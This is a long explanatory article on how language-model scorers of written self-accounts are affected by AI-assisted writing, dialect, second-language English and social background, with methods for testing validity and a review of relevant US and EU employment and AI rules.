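In the second case, AI corrects the applicants' sentences but keeps their own stories. This reduces differences in style while preserving differences in conduct, so the score becomes a better measure of performance. In the third case, AI also adds details that a good answer should contain, such as a private conversation and a checklist, whether or not they are true. Good and bad colleagues then submit much the same story. Style has almost no influence on the score, but neither does performance, and 93 percent of the remaining variation is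 random error.

If only some applicants use AI, differences in style may not shrink at all. Suppose that half of them have AI even out their wording, that this raises their scores by one of the original standard deviations, and that they are as good at the job as the others. The correlation with performance is then 0.50, the same as if nobody used AI, because the gap between users and non-users offsets the smaller differences in writing skill. This could help explain Galdin and Silbert's finding that the letters' scores became more spread out after ChatGPT even as they became less informative.

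In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with or without ChatGPT, then asked employers and investors to judge how much the writers knew. With ChatGPT, the pitches were better but more alike, and the readers' errors increased by 4 to 9 percent. If these are squared errors, as in the paper's theoretical model, a correlation of 0.50 between pitches and expertise would fall to between 0.43 and 0.47, a much smaller loss than the one in the third row of the table.

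ChatGPT made readers' judgments of writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurate. It improved experts' pitches more than non-experts', perhaps because the experts had useful things to say that their English had obscured. This result is closer to the second row of the table. It is also a reason not to assume that every account written with AI is less informative, particularly if the alternative is to judge people partly on their command of English.

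Employers could keep the benefit and limit the loss by allowing help with language but not content. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a field experiment in which writing software that did not generate text increased job seekers' hires and wages, with no sign that employers were less satisfied. Employers could instead ban AI and have applicants write under supervision, making it harder to submit an invented story. Applicants' writing skill and dialect would then affect the score again, and some people might not apply. When the programming forum Stack Overflow banned AI-generated content, answers became longer and showed more expertise, but fewer people took part.

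## Dialect, second-language English and social background

The way an applicant writes can reveal which variety of English she speaks, whether English is her first language and how much money her family had. If a model's rating responds to these clues, people who behaved the same way at work can get different scores. But groups' average scores can also differ because their members did different things, so a gap doesn't prove that a model is biased.

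### Three kinds of group difference

People often confuse three findings. A model may give different scores to two versions of the same message. It may give different average scores to two groups of people, who may or may not perform equally well. Or its scores may predict an outcome less accurately in one group than in another, even if both groups have the same average score.

The two-ingredient equation helps to separate these findings. If random error averages out within each group, the difference between two groups' average scores is

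score gap = *a* × performance gap + *b* × fluency gap

When researchers reword a message without changing what it reports, performance stays the same, so any score gap comes from the wording. When they compare different people, they usually don't know how much the groups differ in performance or fluency. With the earlier weights of 0.5 on performance and 0.7 on fluency, a score gap of 0.35 standard deviations could mean that the groups perform equally well but differ by 0.5 standard deviations in fluency, or that they are equally fluent but differ by 0.7 standard deviations in performance.

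The equation assumes that the weights are the same for everyone. If the weight on performance is 0.5 in one group and 0.2 in another, a high score is much weaker evidence of good performance in the second group. Comparing the groups' averages may not reveal this.

### One message in two varieties

To find out whether wording alone changes a judgment, researchers use matched guise experiments, in which raters judge the same message in two language varieties. In early experiments, from around 1960, people listened to recordings in two languages or dialects and judged the speakers' character. A written version could use this pair of sentences:

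- I usually check the orders before we close.
- I be checking the orders before we close.

Both sentences report the same habit. The second is in African American English, a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak. It uses an unchanging "be" for things a person does regularly. If a model rates the writer of the second sentence as less reliable, the difference can't come from what the writer did.

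In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They put a tweet into an unfinished sentence about the kind of person who would say it, then compared the probabilities the model assigned to different completions. One set contained 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English. Another contained tweets in the two varieties that did not match in meaning. The researchers found that the two sets gave consistent results and combined them in the main results.

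The five adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When prompts named African Americans directly, its top five were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The jobs most strongly associated with the dialect included cook and guard, while those for standard English included professor and economist.

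In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models chose to convict in 68.7 percent of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. When the prompt specified that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7 percent of cases for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English.

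These gaps can't be used to estimate the size of gaps in hiring. A tweet about a bad dream contains no evidence of guilt, so the models could base their judgments on little except its wording, whereas a self-account describes some relevant conduct. Tweets also contain informal spellings such as "cus" and "feelin", which many speakers of African American English would avoid in a job application. Hofmann and colleagues found that models showed stronger stereotypes when texts had more features of the dialect, so a written account with one or two of them would probably have a smaller effect. Transcripts of spoken answers may keep more of these features.

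Hofmann and colleagues concluded from their tests that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against any departure from standard English could adequately explain the results. All eight features of African American English that they examined separately, including the unchanging "be", triggered the stereotypes to some degree.

### Why human feedback did not remove the effect

Developers train chatbots on human feedback by having people judge a model's responses and adjusting the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. They scored the adjectives each model favored from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). For questions that named African Americans, the average rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For text in African American English, the change from −1.15 to −1.03 was not statistically significant.

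The researchers think this happens because developers and the people they employ recognize open racism and remove it, but don't look for prejudice against a dialect. This is plausible, although comparing two models can't establish it. Making models larger did not help either. Larger models processed African American English better but had stronger negative associations with it. An employer therefore can't rule out dialect bias by asking a model about Black applicants, or by checking that it treats typically Black and white names alike.

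### Rating texts alone and side by side

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. They asked the models for ratings from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, which is closer to how an employer would use a model than comparing the probabilities of adjectives.

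When the models rated each tweet alone, they rated tweets in standard English higher on positive traits and lower on negative traits than tweets in African American English. The differences were largest for traits that concern language. The paired *d* was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models for how articulate a tweet was, but below 0.2 for determination, the trait closest to conscientiousness. This is mildly encouraging for employers who want to rate conduct, but the models also rated the tweets in African American English as less intelligent and less polite.

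A paired *d* can make a gap look larger than it would in a ranking of applicants, because it divides the average difference by the spread of the differences within pairs rather than by the spread of the scores. If the two versions' scores have equal spreads and correlate at *r*, the ordinary *d* is

ordinary *d* = paired *d* × √(2(1 − *r*))

With a correlation of 0.8, for example, a paired *d* of 0.60 becomes an ordinary *d* of 0.38.

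The gaps were generally larger when a model was given both versions side by side. In DeepSeek-V3, the effect sizes increased by 52 percent on average. Like the penalty for hedging in direct comparisons, this is a reason to have a model rate accounts one at a time. However, other Llama models that Kondapally and colleagues tested did not consistently show the increase.

Labeling the tweets as standard or African American English made the side-by-side gaps even larger in two of the three models. The researchers contrast this with the earlier finding that models are more positive when a prompt mentions race openly. The two results are compatible because a model can be trained to describe African Americans favorably as a group and still rate writing in the dialect lower.

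Ratings can also be equal when the probabilities behind them differ. Kondapally and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B usually gave more probability to low ratings on positive traits when a tweet was in African American English, even for traits where the final ratings were similar. A scorer that averages all possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, would show this difference as a small gap in scores.

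The researchers tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had first given the standard one. When the model rated tweets alone, the gap shrank for about half the traits and grew for others, though the paper is inconsistent about which traits improved. When the model rated the two versions side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Telling the models to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results varied with the wording of the instruction and from run to run.

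### First-person sentences

*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) used material closer to self-accounts. Its 15 pairs of sentences expressed the same thing in standard and African American English. Most were in the first person, such as one about working long hours to improve one's situation. The sentences are much shorter than most self-accounts, and with only 15 pairs, one or two can change the results noticeably.

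When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to choose whether each writer was a software engineer or a janitor, it chose engineer for seven of the 15 standard English sentences but only one of the 15 in African American English. Phi-4 Mini chose engineer for 13 of the 15 in each dialect. None of the sentences contained evidence about programming or cleaning, so an employer would want the same answers for both. Llama 3.2 said it would trust the writer with an important task for 11 of the standard English sentences and seven of those in African American English.

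An instruction to judge only the content helped Claude Haiku, which then chose engineer for six of the writers using African American English. The same instruction did not help Llama 3.2. Llama did worse when asked to reason step by step about whether dialect was influencing its answer, and rated 14 writers of standard English as trustworthy but only two of African American English. Ullasci and colleagues got the most consistent improvement by having one model call criticize the first answer and another revise it, although they used a language model to measure bias in the answers.

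### Stereotypes or unfamiliar text?

A model might associate a dialect with bad qualities because it has learned stereotypes about the speakers, or because it reacts to any text unlike most of its training data. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) provides some evidence for both explanations. The study used 260 messages, each in four varieties: standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) completed descriptions of the writer as a tenant, neighbor or roommate.

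The models gave more probability to negative adjectives for African American English (paired *d* = 0.184) and Nigerian Pidgin (0.120) than for standard American English, and less for Nigerian Standard English (−0.206). These effects are small. Changing the dialect moved the probabilities only modestly more than swapping trivial statements, such as liking red or liking blue.

The individual adjectives are better evidence of stereotypes than the averages. For Nigerian Pidgin, the probability of "foreign" more than doubled in descriptions of a neighbor, and "corrupt" became 68 percent more likely in descriptions of a tenant. For African American English, the largest increase in descriptions of a neighbor was for "shady". These associations match prejudices about the two groups of speakers, and a general reaction to unfamiliar text would not obviously produce them.

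But for Nigerian Pidgin, both "loud" and "quiet" became more likely in descriptions of a roommate, by similar amounts, which doesn't fit any coherent stereotype. Abdullah and Orji also report a correlation of 0.92 between how hard a variety was for the models to predict and how negatively they described its speakers. That correlation has only four data points, one for each variety, so it is weak evidence that unfamiliarity causes the negative descriptions.

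The favorable result for Nigerian Standard English also calls for caution. The researchers interpret it as a sign that models respond to a variety's prestige as well as to the speaker's origin. But a language model wrote both sets of Nigerian messages and two Nigerian speakers checked them, while people wrote the American ones. Since models often prefer AI writing, they may have been responding to AI authorship rather than to the variety.

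### The same email by learners and native speakers

Second-language writing differs from dialect because it can contain mistakes that the writer would want to correct. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) studies how second-language writing affects judgments of people, using emails by learners of Japanese and native speakers' rewrites of them. The emails asked for a recommendation letter or more time, or declined a request, so they are not self-accounts.

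Each of 1,536 Japanese people read one email and rated the writer on a five-point scale. Six models rated 145 pairs of emails, one email at a time. The table shows how many points lower the learners' versions scored. "Status" covers how intelligent, competent and educated the writer seemed, and "solidarity" covers how approachable, trustworthy and considerate they seemed.

| Quality | Gap for human raters | Gap for GPT-5.4 |
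|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Status | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Solidarity | 0.49 | About 0.22 |

A lower fluency rating is fair, since the learners did write less fluently. The gap in status ratings is harder to defend, because the emails made the same requests and gave no other information about the writers. GPT-5.4's gap was slightly larger than that of the human raters. All six models rated the learners lower on all three qualities, and the effects were weakest in the two smallest models.

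The solidarity gap may be partly justified. A native speaker who rewrites a request may also make it more polite, and a reader could then reasonably consider the writer more considerate. Orita and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may have changed the level of formality.

The models also rated learners differently depending on their first language, whereas the human raters showed no significant differences of this kind. Although the models rated the learners as less competent, their explanations hardly ever mentioned competence. An employer who read the comments about grammar in those explanations might not realize that the grammar had also lowered the competence rating.

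The peer-review experiment found no significant preference between native and non-native styles, but the papers it used contained no learners' mistakes. Such mistakes may affect a model's ratings much more than typically non-native phrasing does.

### Interviews in India and Britain

In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) studied transcripts of video interviews in which real job seekers answered five questions about themselves and their work. They recruited 100 people in India, with 99 usable interviews, and 100 in the UK and Ireland, with 95. The researchers replaced names, places and organizations with placeholders, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash rate each transcript.

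Both models rated the Indian transcripts lower than the UK ones for hireability, positive impression and storytelling. GPT-4o also rated them lower for self-promotion, but Gemini did not. Based on the study's test statistics, a randomly chosen UK transcript would have a higher hireability rating than a randomly chosen Indian one about 76 percent of the time with GPT-4o and 80 percent with Gemini, counting ties as half.

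This comparison involves different people giving different answers, unlike a matched guise experiment. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 at one university. The UK participants came from a paid research platform and spoke English as their first language. They were mostly older, and half were 30 or over. Older people usually have more work experience to describe, which could legitimately raise their ratings. The transcription software may also have made more mistakes with Indian accents, although a manual check found that most errors involved names.

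Rao and colleagues tried to explain the gap with five features of the text, including vocabulary, sentence length and the frequency of hedges. After they controlled for these features, the UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher for hireability on a five-point scale. They suggest that the remaining gap may reflect the models' cultural preferences, but it could also come from the experiences people described, which the five features don't measure. Hedges had no significant relationship with the ratings, so the penalty found in experiments that add hedges to a text may not apply to hedges that speakers use naturally.

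The researchers also tested whether names affect the ratings. They put names that signaled gender, caste and region into 50 of the Indian transcripts, making eight versions of each, and had GPT-4o rate them all. Caste and region had no significant effect, and small effects of gender did not hold up in follow-up tests. This is good evidence about those Indian names, but it doesn't help explain the gap between the countries, because the transcripts in that comparison contained no names. The researchers also didn't compare Indian names with British ones.

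The researchers had no measure of how well the participants could do a job and no ratings from recruiters. They acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect real differences in performance. The models may have been biased against Indian English, but the study can't show how much of the gap such bias would explain.

### Essays with the same human grade

Comparing people with similar human ratings should make groups more alike. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) makes this comparison using 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, written by native speakers of 11 languages. Human raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Gayed trained a version of Google's Gemma 3 on 480 other essays, then used it to score the essays from 0 to 5.

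Within every band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap averaged 0.33 points among medium essays, 0.30 among high ones and 0.21 among low ones. The number of training essays from each language did not explain the pattern, since Chinese had the most and its speakers' essays still scored below average for their bands.

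Gayed's two possible explanations are that the model is biased and that the European essays really are better within each band, since a band covers a range of quality. European essays reached the high band about twice as often (43 percent against 22 percent), so those in the medium band were probably nearer the top of it on average.

The shares of essays in each band allow a rough estimate of this effect. If human scores follow a bell curve in each group, the European essays in the medium band should be about 0.1 points better on average, which is less than a third of the 0.33-point gap. Errors in the human scores could explain some of the rest, because strong essays that raters had marked too low would be more common in the higher-scoring group. The remainder may be bias, but the public data don't include the exact human scores needed to confirm this.

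A score gap that reflects differences in English proficiency is legitimate on the TOEFL but would be construct-irrelevant in a teamwork rating, even if the model had judged everyone's English perfectly.

### Family income in personal essays

Social class shows in the stories people tell as well as in their grammar. In *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income*, Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021) analyzed the personal essays of almost 60,000 applicants to the University of California, who each wrote four essays of up to 350 words. They measured content by sorting words that tend to occur together into 70 topics, and style with 89 word and punctuation counts.

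The topics explained 16 percent of the variance in household income, the style measures 13 percent, and scores on the SAT admissions test 12 percent. For example, wealthier applicants wrote more about seeking answers to big questions, and poorer applicants wrote more about managing their time. A single essay predicted income somewhat less well than all four together.

These results show that a model could favor wealthier applicants, but Alvero and colleagues did not study how anyone rated the essays, so the results don't show that a model would. The topics explained 16 percent of the variance in income, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.4. If a model's scores correlated at 0.5 with the combination of topics that predicts income, and had no other relationship to income, they would correlate with income at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

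Social background could still affect scores even if the scorer ignored grammar and vocabulary. An applicant who describes a research project might score higher than one who describes a job that helped pay the rent. Both accounts might show perseverance, but the rubric or the model may more readily count the research project as evidence of it.

Removing everything related to income could remove useful information. The topics of applicants' essays explained 49 percent of the variance in SAT scores, and much of this relationship remained among applicants with similar incomes. *The topography of thought* found that students whose application essays covered more ground later earned slightly higher grades. This held in subjects such as engineering too, where grades depend less on writing essays, so graders' preference for good writing probably doesn't fully explain the result. Family background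 could still contribute, because it can help students in engineering too.

### When a score works for only one group

A score that is informative about some people can be nearly useless for others. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) compared the Facebook posts of 868 Americans, half of them Black and half white, who had all filled in a standard depression questionnaire. The two groups had a similar mix of ages and genders. People often describe their lives in Facebook posts, but the posts are not self-accounts.

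Earlier research had linked depression to frequent use of words such as "I" and "my". Rai and colleagues found this link among white participants but not among Black participants, who used these words more often overall. Expressions of worthlessness and of not belonging followed the same pattern.

The researchers then trained statistical models on one group's posts and tested them on both groups. The table shows how well the predictions correlated with the questionnaire.

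| Training posts | White participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| From white participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| From Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

With a correlation of 0.39, the more depressed of two randomly chosen people would have the higher predicted score about 63 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.13, this falls to 54 percent, barely better than chance. Training on posts from Black participants did not help, so a lack of such posts in the training data does not fully explain the weaker correlation.

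A model could treat two versions of every sentence identically and still rely on a cue, such as the use of "I", that indicates depression in one group but not in the other. A matched guise experiment would not detect this problem. Equalizing the groups' average scores would not fix it, because the cue would be no more informative than before.

Researchers disagree about the reason for the difference. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways they did not measure, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replies that the result may have more to do with Facebook, where posts are public and people who face prejudice have extra reason to hide signs of mental illness. The questionnaire could also be less accurate for Black participants, which would lower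 the correlation even if their language were just as revealing.

What people write about can also matter. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives* found linguistic markers of depression only in accounts of negative memories. A private account of a bad experience might therefore reveal depression in people whose public posts do not. Before using such accounts for screening, a clinic would have to check, separately for Black and white patients, whether the markers correlate with depression in the kind of account it will collect.

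## Tests that separate performance from style and dialect

Researchers can test what a score reflects in two ways. They can edit the accounts and score them again, which requires only the accounts and access to the scorer. Or they can compare the scores with outside information, such as job performance a year later. Editing shows how the scorer responds to wording and to reported conduct, but only outside information can show whether the scores relate to what people do.

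### Changing the style but not the content

In a style test, a person or a model rewrites real accounts with plainer words, fewer hedges or the grammar of another dialect, while keeping every fact. The scorer then rates both versions of each account, and any consistent difference should come from the style.

These tests need large samples. Walsh and Ivan ran simulations before their rewriting experiments and concluded that they needed at least 500 answers to get a 95 percent confidence interval narrower than 0.2 around each paired *d*. With 20 answers, the interval would be about 0.9 wide, so the test could easily miss a substantial effect of style.

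A rewrite can also change many applicants' rankings even when its average effect on scores is zero. For example, it might raise half the scores by half a point and lower the other half by the same amount. Researchers should therefore report how far individual scores move, and compare this with how far they move when the model rates the same version twice.

The test's most serious weakness is that a rewrite may change the content without anyone noticing. "I be checking the orders before we close" means that the writer does this regularly. A rewriter who doesn't know African American English might turn it into "I am checking the orders", which loses that meaning. The standard English version then contains weaker evidence of reliability, and the test will underestimate any penalty for dialect. Researchers can guard against this by giving the two versions to different readers, having them list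 every action and result, and discarding pairs whose lists don't match.

It also helps to have a control rewrite, in which the same model rephrases each account without changing its style. Researchers subtract the control rewrite's effect on the scores from the effect of the style change. Otherwise, they may mistake a scorer's preference for AI writing for a preference for formal prose.

The size of the effect depends on how far the researchers push the style, so it isn't yet the weight on fluency in the two-ingredient equation. To estimate that weight, they also need to know how much applicants' styles vary. In Walsh and Ivan's experiments, a ten-grade rise in reading level raised scores by 0.33 points, or 0.033 points per grade. If applicants' reading levels had a standard deviation of three grades, one standard deviation would be worth about 0.1 points. The scores had a standard deviation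 of 1.17 points, which gives reading level a weight of

0.1 / 1.17 ≈ 0.09

Reading level accounts for less than 1 percent of the variance. Real applicants' scores would probably vary less, because the researchers deliberately chose answers from across the scale. If the scores varied half as much, the weight on reading level would be about 0.17, or 3 percent of the variance. But this result covers only reading level, and about 80 percent of the students spoke English at a native or near-native level, so the study offers little evidence on second-language writers.

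Passing a style test doesn't show that a score measures performance. A scorer that gave everyone a 3 would pass, and so would one that only counted the colleagues an account mentions.

### Changing the content but not the style

The opposite test changes what the account reports and keeps the wording as similar as possible. For example, "I raised it with him in private" becomes "I raised it with him in public". The length, grammar and tone stay the same, but the conduct is worse, so a teamwork score should fall.

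Researchers have to know which version is better without relying on the kind of general impression they are testing. Castleman and colleagues solved this problem for résumés by adding or removing job qualifications. In self-accounts, researchers can replace a useful action, such as drawing up the checklist, with an irrelevant detail of the same length.

These edits also need checking. Castleman and colleagues reviewed 80 of their résumé pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors, including some where a skill had changed only in the summary at the top. They also dropped pairs that differed by fewer than 120 characters, because such edits were trivial. The corrections changed no model's accuracy by more than 3 percentage points.

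Researchers can learn more by combining both kinds of edit than by making either one alone. They can write four versions of each account, with better or worse conduct in polished or plain prose. If better conduct and polish each raised the average score by 0.6 points, a polished account of a public reprimand would get the same average score as a plain account of a private talk.

The same design can show whether better conduct raises scores equally in different dialects. If it adds 0.6 points in standard English but only 0.3 in African American English, the score is less informative about people who write in African American English.

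Castleman and colleagues call high accuracy on their test "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for real-world validity. This limitation is greater for self-accounts, because a model that gives an applicant credit for using a checklist will give the same credit to one who falsely claims to have used one.

### Scoring answers against the wrong question

A third test keeps each answer unchanged but pairs it with a question its writer never saw. The researchers then score the answer as though it were a reply to that question. Because nobody rewrites the answer, its content can't change by accident. Any points it still earns must come from something other than answering the question, possibly general fluency.

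In Walsh and Ivan's system, 3.7 percent of answers received the lowest possible score when paired with their own questions. The share rose to 13.2 percent with another question about the same skill and 35.0 percent with a question about a different skill. These figures don't show how the system ranks relevant answers, because a scorer could reject irrelevant answers and then rank the rest entirely by their prose.

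Researchers can score each answer against both its own question and a mismatched one, then check whether the same answers score highest on both. A strong correlation would suggest that the scorer ranks people by something unrelated to the question. The ranking might still be legitimate, since an answer about missed deadlines can contain real evidence of skill at handling conflict. Pairing teamwork accounts with questions about a distant subject, such as arithmetic, would make that explanation less likely.

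### Comparing the scorer with a simple baseline

A baseline test checks whether a language model's scores predict an outcome, such as later performance, better than simple features of the text do. Researchers fit a regression that predicts the outcome from only word count, average sentence length, number of spelling errors and similar measures. They then compare its accuracy with that of the model's scores on people whose data was not used to fit the regression. If the regression does just as well, there is no evidence that the model's interpretation of the content improves the prediction. The model might still be using the content, because two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

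The same data allow an employer to estimate how well scores predict performance among people who write equally long accounts. Suppose the score correlates at 0.35 with performance and at 0.60 with length, while length correlates at 0.30 with performance. After controlling for length, the correlation between score and performance is

(0.35 − 0.60 × 0.30) / √((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.30²)) ≈ 0.22

Controlling for length removes more than a third of the original correlation, but that part did not necessarily come from padding. Capable people may write more because they have more to report. An applicant who spoke to her colleague, drew up a checklist and followed up a week later needs more words than one who just complained to the manager. The adjustment therefore also removes some of the credit for her extra actions.

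This overcorrection can occur even when length itself has no effect on the score. For example, a score might depend only on the number of useful actions in an account, so that padding would not raise it. Longer accounts tend to contain more useful actions, so the score could still correlate at 0.60 with length. If the score correlates at 0.35 with performance, and useful actions are the only link between length and performance, then length and performance would correlate at 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21. Controlling for length would then lower the score's correlation with performance from 0.35 to 0.29.

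Adding empty words to accounts can show which explanation is closer to the truth. If the scores don't rise, the scorer probably isn't rewarding length itself, and the uncorrected 0.35 is the better estimate. Controlling for length can also remove too little of the effect of style, because word count misses most other aspects of style.

### Checking scores against performance

An employer can test whether the scores predict performance by scoring accounts at the time of hiring and comparing the scores with performance months later. Supervisors must not see the scores before they evaluate the employees, because a high score could improve the evaluation it is supposed to predict. Detecting a true correlation of 0.20 with 80 percent probability requires about 194 employees, more than many organizations hire for one kind of job.

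Supervisors may also favor articulate employees, so it is safer to choose an outcome that fluency can hardly affect. For the applicant who dealt with half-finished orders, this could be the number of incomplete orders she leaves for the next shift.

Researchers could learn more by filming people working on a group task and having observers count specific actions, such as sharing information or interrupting. Each participant would then describe the task in 100 words and take a separate writing test. Regressing the model's scores on the observers' counts and the writing-test results would estimate how much weight the model gives to performance and to fluency. But the estimates would apply to a single task in a laboratory, where people may behave better than they do at work.

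### Comparing groups

In the earlier example, two groups perform equally well but differ by 0.5 standard deviations in fluency. With a weight of 0.7 on fluency, their average scores differ by 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 standard deviations. The effect on who gets hired depends on the cutoff. The table assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread.

| More fluent group passing | Less fluent group passing | Ratio |
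|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69% | 0.86 |
| 50% | 36% | 0.73 |
| 20% | 12% | 0.58 |
| 5% | 2% | 0.46 |

Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring procedure has an adverse impact on a group. This scorer has the same bias at every cutoff, but it meets the guideline when most people pass and falls far short when few do. At the 20 percent cutoff, the weight on fluency would have to fall from 0.7 to about 0.3 to raise the ratio to 0.8.

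The ratio can't show whether the gap is justified, because it doesn't include performance. To find out, researchers test for differential prediction, which occurs when the same score predicts different performance in different groups. They fit a regression that predicts performance from the score, the person's group and the product of score and group. In this example, with a weight of 0.5 on performance, members of the less fluent group would perform 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 standard deviations better than members of the other group with the same score. An employer who interpreted every 4 the same way would underestimate them.

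The regression can also show that a score is more informative in one group than in another, as happened with the depression predictions based on Facebook posts. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as that study's (0.39 against 0.13), researchers would need about 200 people in each group.

A biased measure of performance can make a biased score look fair. Suppose supervisors' ratings have a weight of 0.5 on performance and 0.4 on fluency. The less fluent group's ratings will then be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 standard deviations lower, although the two groups work equally well. Based on the gap in scores, the regression would predict a gap in ratings of

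(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.4) × 0.35 ≈ 0.19

The predicted and actual gaps are almost identical, so the test would find no bias even though the supervisors and the model would be making the same mistake.

### What laws and professional standards require

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Four US agencies adopted them in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, a law firm's summary. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact can justify it with evidence that scores predict job performance, that the test is a representative sample of the work, or that it measures a construct needed for the work. But under the Guidelines, resemblance to the work isn't sufficient evidence for a test of personality, judgment or leadership. An employer who labels a score "leadership" would therefore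 need data linking the score to job performance or to that construct. The Guidelines also define unfairness as a gap in scores without a matching difference in job performance, which fits the example of equal performance.

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the opinion treats selection procedures as "presumptively job-related" and would require employers to show only that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. A score that mostly reflected fluency could probably meet that standard, but courts don't have to follow the opinion.

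OPM responded by removing references to the Guidelines from federal hiring rules, but it kept the requirement that procedures be job-related and based on a sound analysis of the job. OFCCP, the Labor Department's contractor office, followed with *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, a rule that took effect on October 26 and covers the department's copy of the Guidelines.

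For most private employers, the relevant version is the one from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind that version to the White House for review. The rescission does not appear to have taken effect by early December 2026. DirectEmployers (2026) reports that the government has extended the record-keeping rules through June 2029, so employers must still collect the data on race, ethnicity and sex that they need to compare pass rates.

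Rescinding the Guidelines would not repeal the law they interpret. Representative Scott (2026) pointed out in a letter to the EEOC's chair that Congress wrote the ban on disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it to, into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the basic legal question about any screening device is still whether it measures what the job requires.

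Professional standards call for more evidence than either reading of American law, though they are not binding in themselves. The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American associations, requires evidence for each interpretation of a score. That evidence can concern the test's content, how people or scorers arrive at responses and ratings, how the test's parts relate to one another, how scores relate to other variables, and the consequences of using the test. Style and content edits provide evidence of how scorers arrive at ratings, and correlations with performance provide evidence of how scores relate to other variables. The principles of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology also recommend the regression test for differential prediction.

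The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, according to Ropes & Gray's *Computer Says You're Hired, Fired, Promoted*. A system can be high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision, depending on whether its output heavily influences who advances, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview also lists as high-risk any systems used in education that can determine someone's access to education or career, such as exam scorers.

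Two of the Act's articles come close to requiring validity evidence. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, developers must state what their data are supposed to measure and examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a system to be appropriately accurate and its instructions to state the accuracy figures. But Article 15 doesn't specify what a score has to match to count as accurate, so a developer could just report close agreement with human readers.

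These rules do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the requirements for high-risk hiring systems now take effect on December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The technical standards developers would use to comply are also late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

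### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is a better rubric. Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, scored answers by aspiring school principals in Tennessee. In one task, 188 of them wrote an average of 49 words about a hypothetical choice between two job candidates. Scorers judged how "strong and convincing" the reasoning was, so good prose could raise the rating. In the other task, which was closer to a self-account, 124 people described aloud how they hire teachers. For those answers, the researchers divided reasoning into four narrower criteria, including whether the person used evidence and involved others in decisions.

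Rubin and Grissom gave six models the rubric alone, the rubric with scored examples, or the rubric with examples and step-by-step reasons for each score. More detailed prompts and more capable models made scores less variable and produced strong agreement with trained people. This required several rounds of human review and a set of answers for people to score, which most large employers could do. But stability and agreement don't show that a better rubric reduces the influence of style, so an employer would still have to run a style test with the old and new rubrics.

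Extracting features and combining them with a regression takes more work than having a model rate answers directly. Trained people rated all 26,571 answers used for Walsh and Ivan's scorer. Its scores changed little when the researchers altered the writing style, but it isn't clear how much the design contributed, because they didn't have the same models rate the answers directly. They also warn that less capable models might handle spelling errors less well.

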